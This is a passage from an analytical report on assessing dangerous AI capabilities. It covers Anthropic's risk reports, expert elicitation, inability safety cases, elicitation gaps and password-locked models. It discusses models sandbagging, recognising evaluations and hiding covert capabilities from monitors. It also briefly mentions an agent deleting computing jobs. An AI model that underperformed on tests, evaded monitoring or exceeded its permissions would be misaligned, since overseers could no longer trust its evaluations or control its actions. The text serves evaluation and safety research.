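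METR could use this outside evidence only because it was writing in April, after months of public use. Anthropic had no such evidence when it released the model in February. The absence of reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about most fields, since a company that had automated its own research might not announce it. The episode therefore supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it does not support using the survey to assess the next release.

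### AI research as a proxy for other research

The threat described in Anthropic's Risk Report included rapid automated progress in AI research and in other fields such as robotics, energy and cyberwarfare. Anthropic examined only AI research, which it described as the field it understands best and an "early proxy" for the others. If AI research is automated first, a model that cannot automate it cannot automate the other fields either.

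METR thought this was probably correct but saw the lack of an explicit argument as a significant fault. It suggested comparing AI with human experts in each field, running controlled trials to measure how much AI helps those experts, or collecting the impressions of people who have tried to automate their own work. In fields where models are still very weak, a simple benchmark might be enough. METR did not settle the question because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

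There are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. Most of it takes place on computers, and many experiments give quick results, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. AI companies also have the skills and motive to automate it. Anthropic looked at several other fields for its August Risk Report, and the findings that thezvi relays are consistent with this expectation. One person working in robotics estimated that AI had sped up research there by 10%, though a single interview is weak evidence about a whole field. In biotechnology, language models had so far had little effect on development time because of physical bottlenecks.

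Cybersecurity is a more awkward case, because it also takes place on computers and gives quick results. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, report that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations on its own in an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Three months after that announcement, Anthropic judged that its newest model could not replace an entry-level AI researcher. This shows that a model can do most of the work in one dangerous field while still falling short in AI research. It does not refute the proxy, because carrying out an attack is different from inventing new methods of attack.

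### What had changed by August 2026

By August, Anthropic had a new internal test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that came up in the company's own work and that its staff eventually solved. Anthropic removed the problems that its model Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. thezvi gives the following scores.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
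| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 (internal use only) | 62.8% |
| Level that Anthropic thinks would mark full substitution for its research staff | 85% |

CoBench avoids several faults of the survey. Its problems are real, their answers are known, and the result does not depend on how employees feel about a launch. Scores also still have room to rise. But Anthropic removed the easiest problems, which lowers the scores. If it removed 400 of 1,000 problems, for example, a model that solved all 400 and 54.8% of the remaining 600 would have solved about 73% of the original set.

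This filter also puts Mythos Preview at a slight disadvantage, because Anthropic removed the problems on which it did best. Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview may therefore overstate its improvement. Mythos 5 still scored lower than Mythos Preview, and Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 does not have this problem.

The 85% mark is a judgement too. Finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, and the staff survey had found Opus 4.6 weakest at other parts, such as setting priorities and managing long, ambiguous projects. A model could score above 85% and still lack these skills, or score lower and still speed up research a great deal. CoBench contains only problems that people solved, so it provides no direct evidence about whether a model could solve problems that people failed to solve.

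Anthropic also uses a threshold based on speed, which is met if automating AI research has doubled the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began to help. This covers the possibility METR raised that research accelerates greatly while people remain in charge. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This comparison is also difficult, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have worked without AI.

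Anthropic concluded that its models could not yet replace its whole research staff. According to Axios, the company admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". thezvi agrees with the conclusion but finds it less reassuring than it sounds. He notes that a substantial number of engineers now thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. In February, Anthropic had set the threshold at replacing one entry-level researcher. A reader who compared only the company's two conclusions could miss how much opinion had changed.

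### How structured elicitation works

Other fields have long had to estimate how likely events are when nobody can test them directly, such as accidents at nuclear power stations. These fields often use structured expert elicitation, a set of procedures for turning expert opinion into probabilities with less bias than an ordinary survey. The software company from the earlier example could use it to estimate the chance that criminals using an AI model will lock a clinic's appointment records.

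The company first divides the question into parts that different people know about, because few people could answer the whole question well. A security researcher can estimate how often the model would produce a working attack program. A former police investigator knows more about whether criminal groups would use the program, and a clinic's computer manager knows how long the clinic takes to install software updates. Asking about the parts separately also shows where the experts disagree.

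Next, the company asks each expert to privately give a low, a best and a high estimate instead of a single number, chosen so that the truth should fall between the low and high 90% of the time. The experts then see each other's answers, discuss their reasons and privately revise their own estimates. Collecting the first answers in private stops a confident or senior person from setting the number for everyone. The discussion reveals misunderstandings, including the kind that Anthropic suspected in its survey, and every expert gets the same chance to revise.

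Organisers can use calibration questions to check how far to trust the experts' ranges. These questions concern the same subject and have answers that the organisers know but the experts don't, such as how many days clinics took to install a particular update last year. If an expert's 90% ranges are accurate, about nine in ten should contain the right answer. An expert whose ranges contain only five answers out of ten is probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 600 times. The organisers can widen that expert's ranges or give them less weight. The check is less reliable for estimates about a future AI model, because someone who knows a great deal about past attacks may still misjudge what new software makes possible.

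Finally, the company pools the answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of some step at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The result depends on the method:

| Method | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 11.6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 5.7% |
| Median | 5% |

The expert who answered 40% has a large influence on the ordinary average, which is useful if that person knows something the others don't but misleading if they misunderstood the question. The company should choose how to combine the estimates before it sees them. It should also publish the individual estimates, because a reader who sees only "5%" would not know that one of the five experts answered 40%.

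### Combining the answers in a Bayesian network

The company now needs to combine its estimates for the separate parts. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks for AI-related cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point, or node, represents something uncertain, and arrows show which nodes affect which others. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that lead into it. Using these conditional probabilities avoids the mistake of multiplying the probabilities of steps as if the steps were independent.

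A network for the clinics could have three nodes: the result of the company's 30-update test, whether the model can write attack programs, and whether a clinic suffers an attack within a year. The company was 30% confident that the model had the capability before the test, and about 12% confident after 30 failures, allowing for a poor test set-up. Suppose its experts estimate that a clinic's chance of an attack is 25% if the model has the capability and 5% if it doesn't. (These figures are again only illustrative.) The overall chance after the test is

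0.12 × 25% + 0.88 × 5% = 7.4%.

The estimated probability of an attack on a clinic is now 7.4%, down from 11% before the test. It would be 5% if the model certainly lacked the capability, so the possibility that the model has it still adds 2.4 percentage points. The company can also use the network to reason from an attack back to the capability. If a clinic were attacked, the company's confidence that the model has the capability should rise from 12% to about 41% (3.0 / 7.4).

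The company can also work out which disagreements affect the overall result most. If experts' estimates of the risk with a capable model range from 10% to 60%, the overall result ranges from 5.6% to 11.6%. If their estimates of the risk without one range from 2% to 10%, the result ranges from 4.8% to 11.8%. The company would therefore gain as much from better figures on ordinary crime as from agreement about what a capable model would do.

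Jackson and colleagues recommend networks partly because many developers base their thresholds for cyber risk only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting these to harm. In a network, a team can use results from benchmarks and red-teaming to help estimate the probabilities at particular nodes, then update them as new evidence arrives. They apply this approach to phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing passwords or other information. They consider how AI helps attackers write more realistic and personalised messages, automate their systems and make more attempts, and how it helps defenders.

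A network can still give a false impression of precision. A node with five yes-or-no inputs needs 32 probabilities, and experts may have little basis for most of them. The diagram also contains only the routes to harm that its designers thought of, and estimating those more carefully won't reveal any they missed.

The hardest thing to estimate is often how a test score relates to real-world ability. In one biology test, Opus 4.6 scored 60% on questions about unusual biological knowledge, while biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on a subset of them. Anthropic expected a model with a low score to be unable to help create new biological weapons. But it could not say what score would indicate danger, because nobody knew how to relate the scores to the threat model.

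In the other, experts with doctorates used the model to write laboratory instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally treated an average below 4.5 mistakes as an important warning. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of turning written instructions into real laboratory work. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, and an earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so neither group's average fell below either threshold. But the Opus 4.5 group was only about one mistake from the old threshold and almost four from the new one, so how close the model seemed to danger depended on where Anthropic set the threshold.

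Structured elicitation could make such a judgement easier to check. Before seeing the results, each expert would estimate the chance that a specified kind of attacker could succeed using instructions with six critical mistakes, then four, then two. The estimates would give a rough curve relating score to risk, with a range at each point, in place of a single pass mark. If the ranges were too wide to distinguish the risk at six mistakes from the risk at two, the team would learn that the test could not settle the question.

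### A checklist for surveys and expert estimates

Each item below addresses a weakness in one of the cases above and can help a team write a survey or a reader judge one.

1. **Decision rule.** Decide before collecting answers what result would count as reaching the threshold. Five positive answers out of 16 had no agreed meaning.
2. **Answer options.** Let people give percentages, or include options as low as the risk the team hopes to demonstrate. Answers of "below 50%" cannot support "very low".
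3. **Wording.** Use a neutral title and neutral questions. Do not tell respondents which abilities the company expects to be missing.
4. **Experience.** Record which version of the model each person used, with what tools and for how long.
5. **Follow-up.** Contact people who gave every kind of answer, or a random selection, and publish the counts from before and after.
6. **Missing answers.** Report them as missing, even if the respondent's view seems obvious.
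7. **Sample size.** State the margin of error, and remember that colleagues who have seen the same demonstrations may share the same mistakes.
8. **Calibration.** Include questions whose answers the team can check, such as how long a recent task took with and without the model.
9. **Partial automation.** Ask how much the model speeds up work as well as whether it could replace someone.
10. **Proxies.** Give separate evidence for any conclusion about a field that the survey did not cover.
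11. **Pass marks.** Write down who chose each mark and why, and explain any later change. This applies to the 0.6 for research projects and the 85% for CoBench as much as to the virology trial.
12. **Timing.** Separate the evidence available at the time of the decision from evidence that arrived later. A conclusion that only later evidence supports was a guess when the team acted on it.

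## Setting an upper limit on what a model could do

Experts can tell a developer how likely they think it is that a model has a capability. To release the model without special safeguards, the developer usually needs the firmer conclusion that the model's ability stays below some level however skilfully people use it. Barnett and Thiergart argued that current evaluation methods cannot establish such a limit. Developers therefore combine test results with assumptions about the tests, the likely attackers and the model.

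### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AISI, provides a template for offensive cyber capabilities. It uses an inability argument, which claims that the model can't cause the harm even without safeguards. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* notes that developers implicitly rely on this argument whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

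The template has four stages.

1. **Risk models.** The developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses exercises that require the same skills. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. The pass mark comes from how well people at different skill levels do without the model.
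3. **Test settings.** The model attempts the exercises alone or with some human supervision, or people attempt them with its help.
4. **Results.** The developer shows that the model could not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, and that the testers drew out its full ability.

Each stage depends on an assumption, and Goemans and colleagues list ways in which the assumptions could fail.

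| Stage | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list includes the easiest routes to serious harm | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the exercises could not help with a real attack | Commercial pressure leads evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly |
| Test settings | The settings cover the ways attackers would use the model | An attacker builds an agent that does better than a person chatting with the model |
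| Results | The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could | An attacker has better training examples, or the model sandbagged |

The template can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so it relies on detecting them after release. It also leaves some assumptions unsupported, including that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability.

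Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. Doing so would make a long argument look less certain. A developer that was 90% sure of each of the four assumptions, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold (0.9^4). If one of them failed, the model might still be safe, but the developer could no longer use this argument to show it.

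### Why failure at an easy step counts for more

AISI argues that a developer using the template need only examine the easiest risk models, rather than test every possible attack, because a system that can't carry out the easiest harmful actions very probably can't carry out harder ones. Similarly, a model that can't do a step an attack requires can't carry out that attack.

Tests of a single step are also more informative than tests of the whole attack. A model that completes each of five steps 60% of the time, independently, would complete the whole attack in about 8% of attempts (0.6^5). Twenty attempts at the whole attack would all fail about 20% of the time, so testers who saw 20 failures couldn't rule out such a model. But if they tested one step 20 times, the chance of 20 failures would be 0.4^20, about one in 90 million.

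A model can also fail a long task for reasons unrelated to the dangerous skill, such as a missing tool or an instruction misread early on. Testers can find and fix these problems more easily in a short task, and they are more likely to have correct examples of it for fine-tuning the model.

The step has to be necessary, though. The clinic software company might test whether a model can work out which flaw an update repairs. If the criminal group could find the flaw described on a public website, the model's failure on that test would not protect the clinics.

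The step also has to be easy for a model. Fithian's comparison of human times with AI results showed that a task's difficulty may differ between people and models, so a team should rank tasks by how well earlier models did on them where it can, and use human judgement only for the rest.

An inability argument gets weaker as models improve. AISI advises developers to be less confident in it as scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more and sandbagging becomes more plausible. For more capable systems, developers would also have to show that their safeguards work.

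Such an argument can soon stop applying to new models. In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require the model to act reliably for a long time while evading detection. The company also set conditions for applying the same analysis to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

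### Estimating the elicitation gap

The last assumption in the template is that testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could. Nobody can measure the elicitation gap directly, since part of it consists of improvements that nobody has made yet. But a team can measure how much its own results improve as it tries harder. It starts with the model as the public would use it and adds one kind of help at a time:

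1. a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests;
2. better prompts, tools and supporting software;
3. more computation, for longer reasoning or more attempts;
4. fine-tuning on examples of the task.

The gains vary widely. In earlier examples, reducing refusals added 15 points to a biology score, while improving the supporting software added 29 points on programming problems and 66 on a cybersecurity test.

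How hard a team should try to elicit a model's capabilities depends on the attacker in its threat model. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort if the attacker is unsophisticated. For a sophisticated attacker, they want testers to use the best known methods and keep revising them on a set of practice tasks, separate from the final test. Testers should stop only when no remaining failure has an avoidable cause and more work brings little improvement. They should also follow public leaderboards to see what others get out of similar models.

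If successive rounds of work raised a model's score from 10% to 22%, 31%, 35% and 36%, a team might reasonably conclude that its current methods were near their limit. A better method could still exist, as the late discovery of step-by-step prompting for GPT-3 shows.

Some kinds of help give a model a new ability instead of eliciting one it already has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) uses translation from French as an example. A prompt that asks a model to imitate a professional translator reveals what the model can already do, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary supplies some of the knowledge it needs. An attacker won't care about this distinction, and if a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. The upper limit therefore has to include abilities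 that other people could add.

### Hiding a capability and trying to recover it

A low score after fine-tuning is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if fine-tuning would have revealed that ability. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training "password-locked" models, which answer well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They then tried different methods of recovering the hidden performance without the password. They could tell how much each method had missed by comparing the results with how well the model did when given the password.

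The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four kinds of task: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU.

| What the testers had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration of a task with a long answer | Often most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred correct answers to MMLU questions | Most of it |
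| Demonstrations by a weaker model, Llama 7B | More than Llama 7B's own level, but often far below the hidden level |
| No good demonstrations, but a way to mark answers | Most of it for programs and code faults, less for mathematics |

When the testers had no demonstrations to train on, they used reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the testers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This works only if the locked model sometimes gives a good answer. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the subject that there were few good answers to reward.

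Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The experiments with Llama 7B suggest that this could leave much of a stronger model's ability hidden. Testers would have the same problem with any ability that exceeded their own, because nobody could write a good demonstration of it. They also couldn't safely grade a model's attempts to make a biological weapon, so fine-tuning is least reliable for some of the most important capabilities.

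More encouragingly, training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But fine-tuning on a subject that the researchers had never locked was not very effective. So fine-tuning on harmless science would work well for revealing a model's knowledge of weapons only if the model was also underperforming in harmless science.

Fine-tuning might have worked so well because the researchers had also used it to hide the capabilities, and fine-tuning can change a model only superficially. To check this, they used very small models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training. Unlocking the ability in these models required two to four times as much data, but the total was still small.

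Real hidden capabilities may be harder to recover than password-locked ones, because a password lock is a simple rule and a model could underperform for more complicated reasons. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives the same warning about its own positive results from training. Its "blue team" had to identify which of ten models were sandbagging. Several ways of examining or disturbing the models' internals looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were which, so the paper does not present this as strong evidence that the blue team could have won with those methods.

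Researchers have also built models that should be harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) takes a password-locked model and trains both its answers and its internal representations to differ when the password is absent. To recover the hidden ability, the method compares the model's attention heads (components that pass information between words) when the model underperforms and when it answers properly.

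Someone who doesn't know the password can't observe the second condition directly, so the testers write the first few words of the model's answer themselves, a technique called prefill. This needs no training or demonstrations, and it brings back part of the hidden ability. That is enough to indicate which attention heads might be involved.

### Choosing a safety margin

Since testers may miss some of a model's ability, a developer can leave a safety margin by setting its threshold below the level it considers dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend "sufficiently conservative" thresholds to allow for attackers who have better data or who keep their improvements secret. But they offer no formula for setting them, and AISI leaves open what the thresholds should be.

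A team can reasonably start with how far users of earlier models exceeded the testers' best results. Suppose experts think a model would be useful to criminals if it solved 50% of a set of exercises, and the testers' best result with a new model is 20%. Suppose also that users of five earlier models eventually beat the testers' best results by 4, 6, 9, 12 and 25 points. A margin of 25 points would have been enough for all five. Adding it to the new model's 20% gives an upper limit of 45%, which is below 50%, so the model would pass.

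This record of five models is too short to give much assurance. If the new model resembles those five, there is a one in six chance that its gap will be the largest yet. Lowering that chance to one in twenty would take 19 earlier gaps, and models and tests change too fast for anyone to collect 19 comparable ones.

Percentage points are also a poor unit for a margin. On the logistic curve used in educational testing, an improvement in ability that raised one model's score from 5% to 28%, a gain of 23 points, would raise another's from 20% to 65%, a gain of 45. A margin based on the past gains of weak models can therefore be too small for a stronger one. The developer should compare gains on the ability scale and then convert the result back into a score.

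A developer also has to judge which attackers to consider and how long people will keep finding better ways to use the model. The margin should be larger if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because it can't withdraw them when someone discovers a better method. The level at which a model becomes dangerous is also uncertain, as Anthropic's revision of its virology threshold showed.

### What zero successes can prove

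A team often has to set a limit when a model has never succeeded at all. Let p be the model's chance of success at each attempt. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table shows the expected number of successes in a million uses if the true rate were at the limit.

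| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit | Successes in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

The clinic software company's 30 failures put the limit at 9.5%, just under the one in ten that worried the company. That limit would be useful if a criminal group could make only a few attempts, but nearly useless for a model that people use millions of times. Even after 100,000 failures in a row, the model could still succeed 30 times in a million uses. The team would need about 3 million failures in a row to lower the limit to one in a million.

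The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a hundred attempts might be ten tries at each of ten tasks. Repeating a task may add little information, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. If repeats added none, the team would have only ten observations, and its upper limit on the share of such tasks the model could do would be 26% instead of 3%.

A team that sets limits on many capabilities should expect some of those limits to be wrong. If 20 capabilities each had a true success rate exactly at the 95% limit, the chance that at least one test would show no successes would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20). To keep that chance at 5% for the whole set, the team needs a more conservative limit of about 6/n for each capability, which means running about twice as many attempts to reach the same limit.

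### Forecasting the rarest successes

The 3/n rule treats all requests as equally likely to succeed. In practice, one wording might succeed once in a billion tries and another once in a thousand. When millions of people use a model, the most effective requests can matter more than the average.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the effect of these unusual requests. It uses the "elicitation probability" of each request in a test set, which is the chance that the request produces the behaviour of interest. This can be useful even if the behaviour never occurs in the test, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and testers can use those probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer.

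The forecast depends on the highest probabilities in the sample. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, describes how the largest value tends to grow with the size of a sample. A convenient way to apply it is to convert each probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher probability. If the share of requests above a given score falls exponentially at the top end of the range, the highest score expected among n requests is about

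s(n) = μ + β ln n

where μ and β come from fitting a line to the highest scores in the test. Every tenfold increase in the number of requests then adds the same amount to the highest score.

Suppose the most effective request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most effective in 1,000 has a probability of one in 100,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 11.5, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by about 0.83. If that pattern continues, −ln p would be about 6.7 for a million requests, or a probability of roughly one in 800. For a billion requests, the probability would be about 2%. A test with 1,000 requests would almost certainly have shown no harmful answers, but by this forecast a harmful answer is fairly likely once enough people use the model.

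The forecast fails if the test requests don't resemble the real ones. A sample of ordinary customers' questions contains little information about what someone would ask after spending a week looking for a harmful answer. That person might find a request more effective than any the formula predicts among a billion ordinary ones. The most effective requests might also belong to a group the sample missed, such as requests in a rare language.

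The paper suggests building test sets from a developer's past queries, in the hope that these will resemble future ones for many risks, or running small trials before a wide release. Testers can also search deliberately for requests that produce the behaviour. This finds the extreme cases sooner, but requires an assumption about how well their search matches an attacker's. The paper also proposes that future versions check how well the formula fits and add uncertainty estimates. After release, a developer can update the forecast by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far. This accounts for some changes in how people use the model, but comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

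### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

All these limits assume that a model performs in a test as it would elsewhere. If it sandbags, more attempts won't reveal what it can do. In the clinic example, after 30 failures the company still saw about a 12% chance that its model could write attack programs. A million failures would lower that only to about 11%, because the test could have been misleading every time.

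Sandbagging is different from evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, and someone could train a model to underperform on certain questions whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. The combination is most worrying because a model that could tell tests from real use could underperform only in tests.

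According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. Anthropic also says that a model could temporarily lower its performance on a test of dangerous capabilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice.

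Anthropic says that a model might score low on a test of its ability to deceive because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, which would be an admirable reason. A misaligned model might instead underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. In both cases, the score would be equally misleading about what the model can do.

Anthropic's main response is to make tests harder to recognise. It builds some scenarios from real internal records and runs them on realistic infrastructure. Kumari reports that the company also intends to keep developing arguments that do not depend on realistic tests. That is sensible, because when a model shows no signs of awareness in a realistic test, it may not have recognised the test, or it may have recognised it without leaving any sign.

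Fine-tuning offers a more direct check. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could not resist it without a sudden, large jump in capabilities, which developers might notice in the trend from earlier models. But they acknowledge that fine-tuning can fail if the demonstrations are poor or do not suit the model. A team can also predict each score from the model's other results and compare the prediction with the actual score. If a model does well at every kind of programming except finding security flaws, where it does worse than its predecessor, the team should investigate. The gap could come from sandbagging or from ordinary differences in training.

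Recent system cards show how these doubts affect an overall judgement. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic repeated its assessment that the alignment risk from Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, was very low, and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. By September, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

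### The claim about covert capabilities

Claim 1 of Anthropic's August Risk Report is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and limit their behaviour. According to thezvi, Anthropic's evidence is that its models are bad at reasoning in ways that people can't follow, leaving relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act.

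The Risk Report says that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. For example, Anthropic treats the fact that it has not observed severe misalignment as evidence that severe misalignment is unlikely. That inference works only if its models couldn't hide such misalignment.

Finding no evidence of something can be good evidence that it isn't there, as long as the search would probably have found it. Let c be the probability, before testing, that a model has strong covert capabilities, and d the probability that the tests would reveal them if it did. If the tests find nothing and never raise false alarms, the remaining probability is

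c(1 − d) / (c(1 − d) + 1 − c).

If c is 20%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the tests would reveal the capability | Probability that remains after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

However, d depends on the capability in question. A model slightly good at evasion would probably make mistakes that testers could see, but a model very good at it might make none. The tests could therefore be reliable for weak covert capabilities but unreliable for the strong ones that the claim is about.

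A developer can still strengthen the argument by openly asking a model to keep a secret or disguise what it is doing, and encouraging it to succeed. If the model really tries but repeatedly fails in clumsy ways, it has failed at an easier step. The developer can also compare successive models. If the ability grows gradually, a weaker version should appear in one model before a strong version appears in the next. This comparison would not support the argument if the ability jumped between two models.

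Teams can also measure d with models that have a known hidden ability, as in the auditing game, but small trials again give only weak limits. If testers identified ten out of ten such models, the 95% lower limit on their detection rate would be 74% (0.05^(1/10)). With c at 20%, that rate would leave a 6% chance that a model had strong covert capabilities after the tests found nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* says that its own ten models and single blue team were too few to estimate detection rates.

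METR (2026) raised a similar issue in its March review of Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, a value like d that gives the chance the assessment would have detected a problem. It also found the reasoning too weak in several places.

thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though he is sceptical of the particular evidence. Most of it comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to recognise those. He also objects that the argument assumes Anthropic would detect misalignment mainly by reading what a model writes as it reasons. Anthropic itself treats evaluation awareness as only a partial weakness in its alignment assessments. In thezvi's view, the weakness is much greater if the model is in fact dangerously misaligned, and that is the case in which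 the assessment matters most. In the formula, this means that testers should estimate d for a model that has the capability and a reason to hide it, and not for the models they are used to.

Even if Claim 1 is true, it limits only what a model could do in secret. An agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs without needing any covert capability.

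## Deciding what to do when a capability cannot be ruled out

An upper limit on a model's ability is often too loose to show whether the model is dangerous. The developer still has to choose whether to release the model and with which safeguards. That choice depends on how likely the capability is and how bad a mistake in either direction would be.

### Two burdens of proof

A safety policy can require safeguards once someone has shown that a model has a capability, or it can require them unless someone has ruled it out. A developer with poor evidence would release its model as usual under the first rule but would have to apply the safeguards under the second.

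After its test, the clinic software company put the chance that the AI model could write attack programs at 12%. Suppose a capability counts as "shown" when its probability is above 95% and "excluded" when it is below 5%. The company would then take no precautions if its policy required them only after a capability was shown, and full precautions if its policy required them until a capability was excluded.

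The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for a capability. If safeguards apply only after tests show the capability, a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason not to build harder tests. Requiring safeguards until it is ruled out gives the developer a reason to pay for good tests, but also to interpret weak ones in its own favor. In an article on Anthropic's biology thresholds, gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias verdicts towards "not crossed". It suggests intermediate warning levels, so that uncertain evidence would lead to more caution.

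Anthropic uses both approaches, one for each of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of a known kind. Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model has reached this threshold, and it conservatively treats its recent models as if they had. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has judged that its models have not reached it.

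### When a precaution pays

A simple rule connects the probability of a capability to the decision. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the harm they would avert if it does. The expected benefit of the safeguards is pH, so they are worth having when

p > C / H.

H is the harm that the safeguards would prevent, averaged over all cases, including those where nobody misuses the model.

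To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the clinic software company serves 200 clinics and an attack costs a clinic $40,000. By its experts' earlier estimates, the capability would raise a clinic's yearly chance of an attack from 5% to 25%. That would add 40 attacks a year, at a cost of $1.6 million. For $90,000 a year, the company could hire staff to install every update within a day. It expects this to prevent three-quarters of the additional attacks, which would save $1.2 million. The precaution is worth its cost if p is above 90,000 / 1,200,000, or 7.5%.

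At a probability of 12%, the company should hire the staff. If its test had been reliable enough to lower the probability to 2%, the company should not hire them. Faster updates would also stop some criminals who don't use the model. If that saved $40,000 a year, the net cost of hiring the staff would be $50,000 and the threshold would fall to about 4%.

The company could also look for better evidence first. A perfect test would save it the $90,000 in the 88% of cases where the model lacks the capability, so the test would be worth up to $79,200 if no attacks happened during testing.

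By the same rule, waiting until a capability is 95% certain makes sense only if the drawbacks of the safeguards are 95% as bad as the harm they would avert. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, the drawbacks of filtering dangerous requests are far smaller than that, which favours filtering unless the capability is ruled out. The case for acting is weaker when the precaution is very disruptive, such as stopping development.

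### Why the inputs are rarely known

For a catastrophic risk, the estimates can be so uncertain that the rule gives no clear answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that safeguards against biological misuse cost a developer and its users $50 million a year. The expected harm from a capable model without safeguards might be anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion, and the safeguards might prevent 10% to 90% of it. At the low end of both ranges, the safeguards avert $100 million of harm, and the developer should use them only if p is above 50%. At the high end, they avert $900 billion, and the threshold falls to about 0.006%. A developer that put p at 5% could therefore justify either using the safeguards or going without them.

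The safeguards avert less harm if a competitor offers the same help without them, because attackers can switch to the competitor's model. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August Risk Report considers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add to what other developers have already created. The added risk is useful to know, but it is a poor reason to drop a safeguard, because if every developer reasoned that way, no developer would have safeguards.

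Safeguards also prevent no harm when someone has switched them off, as in the case The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

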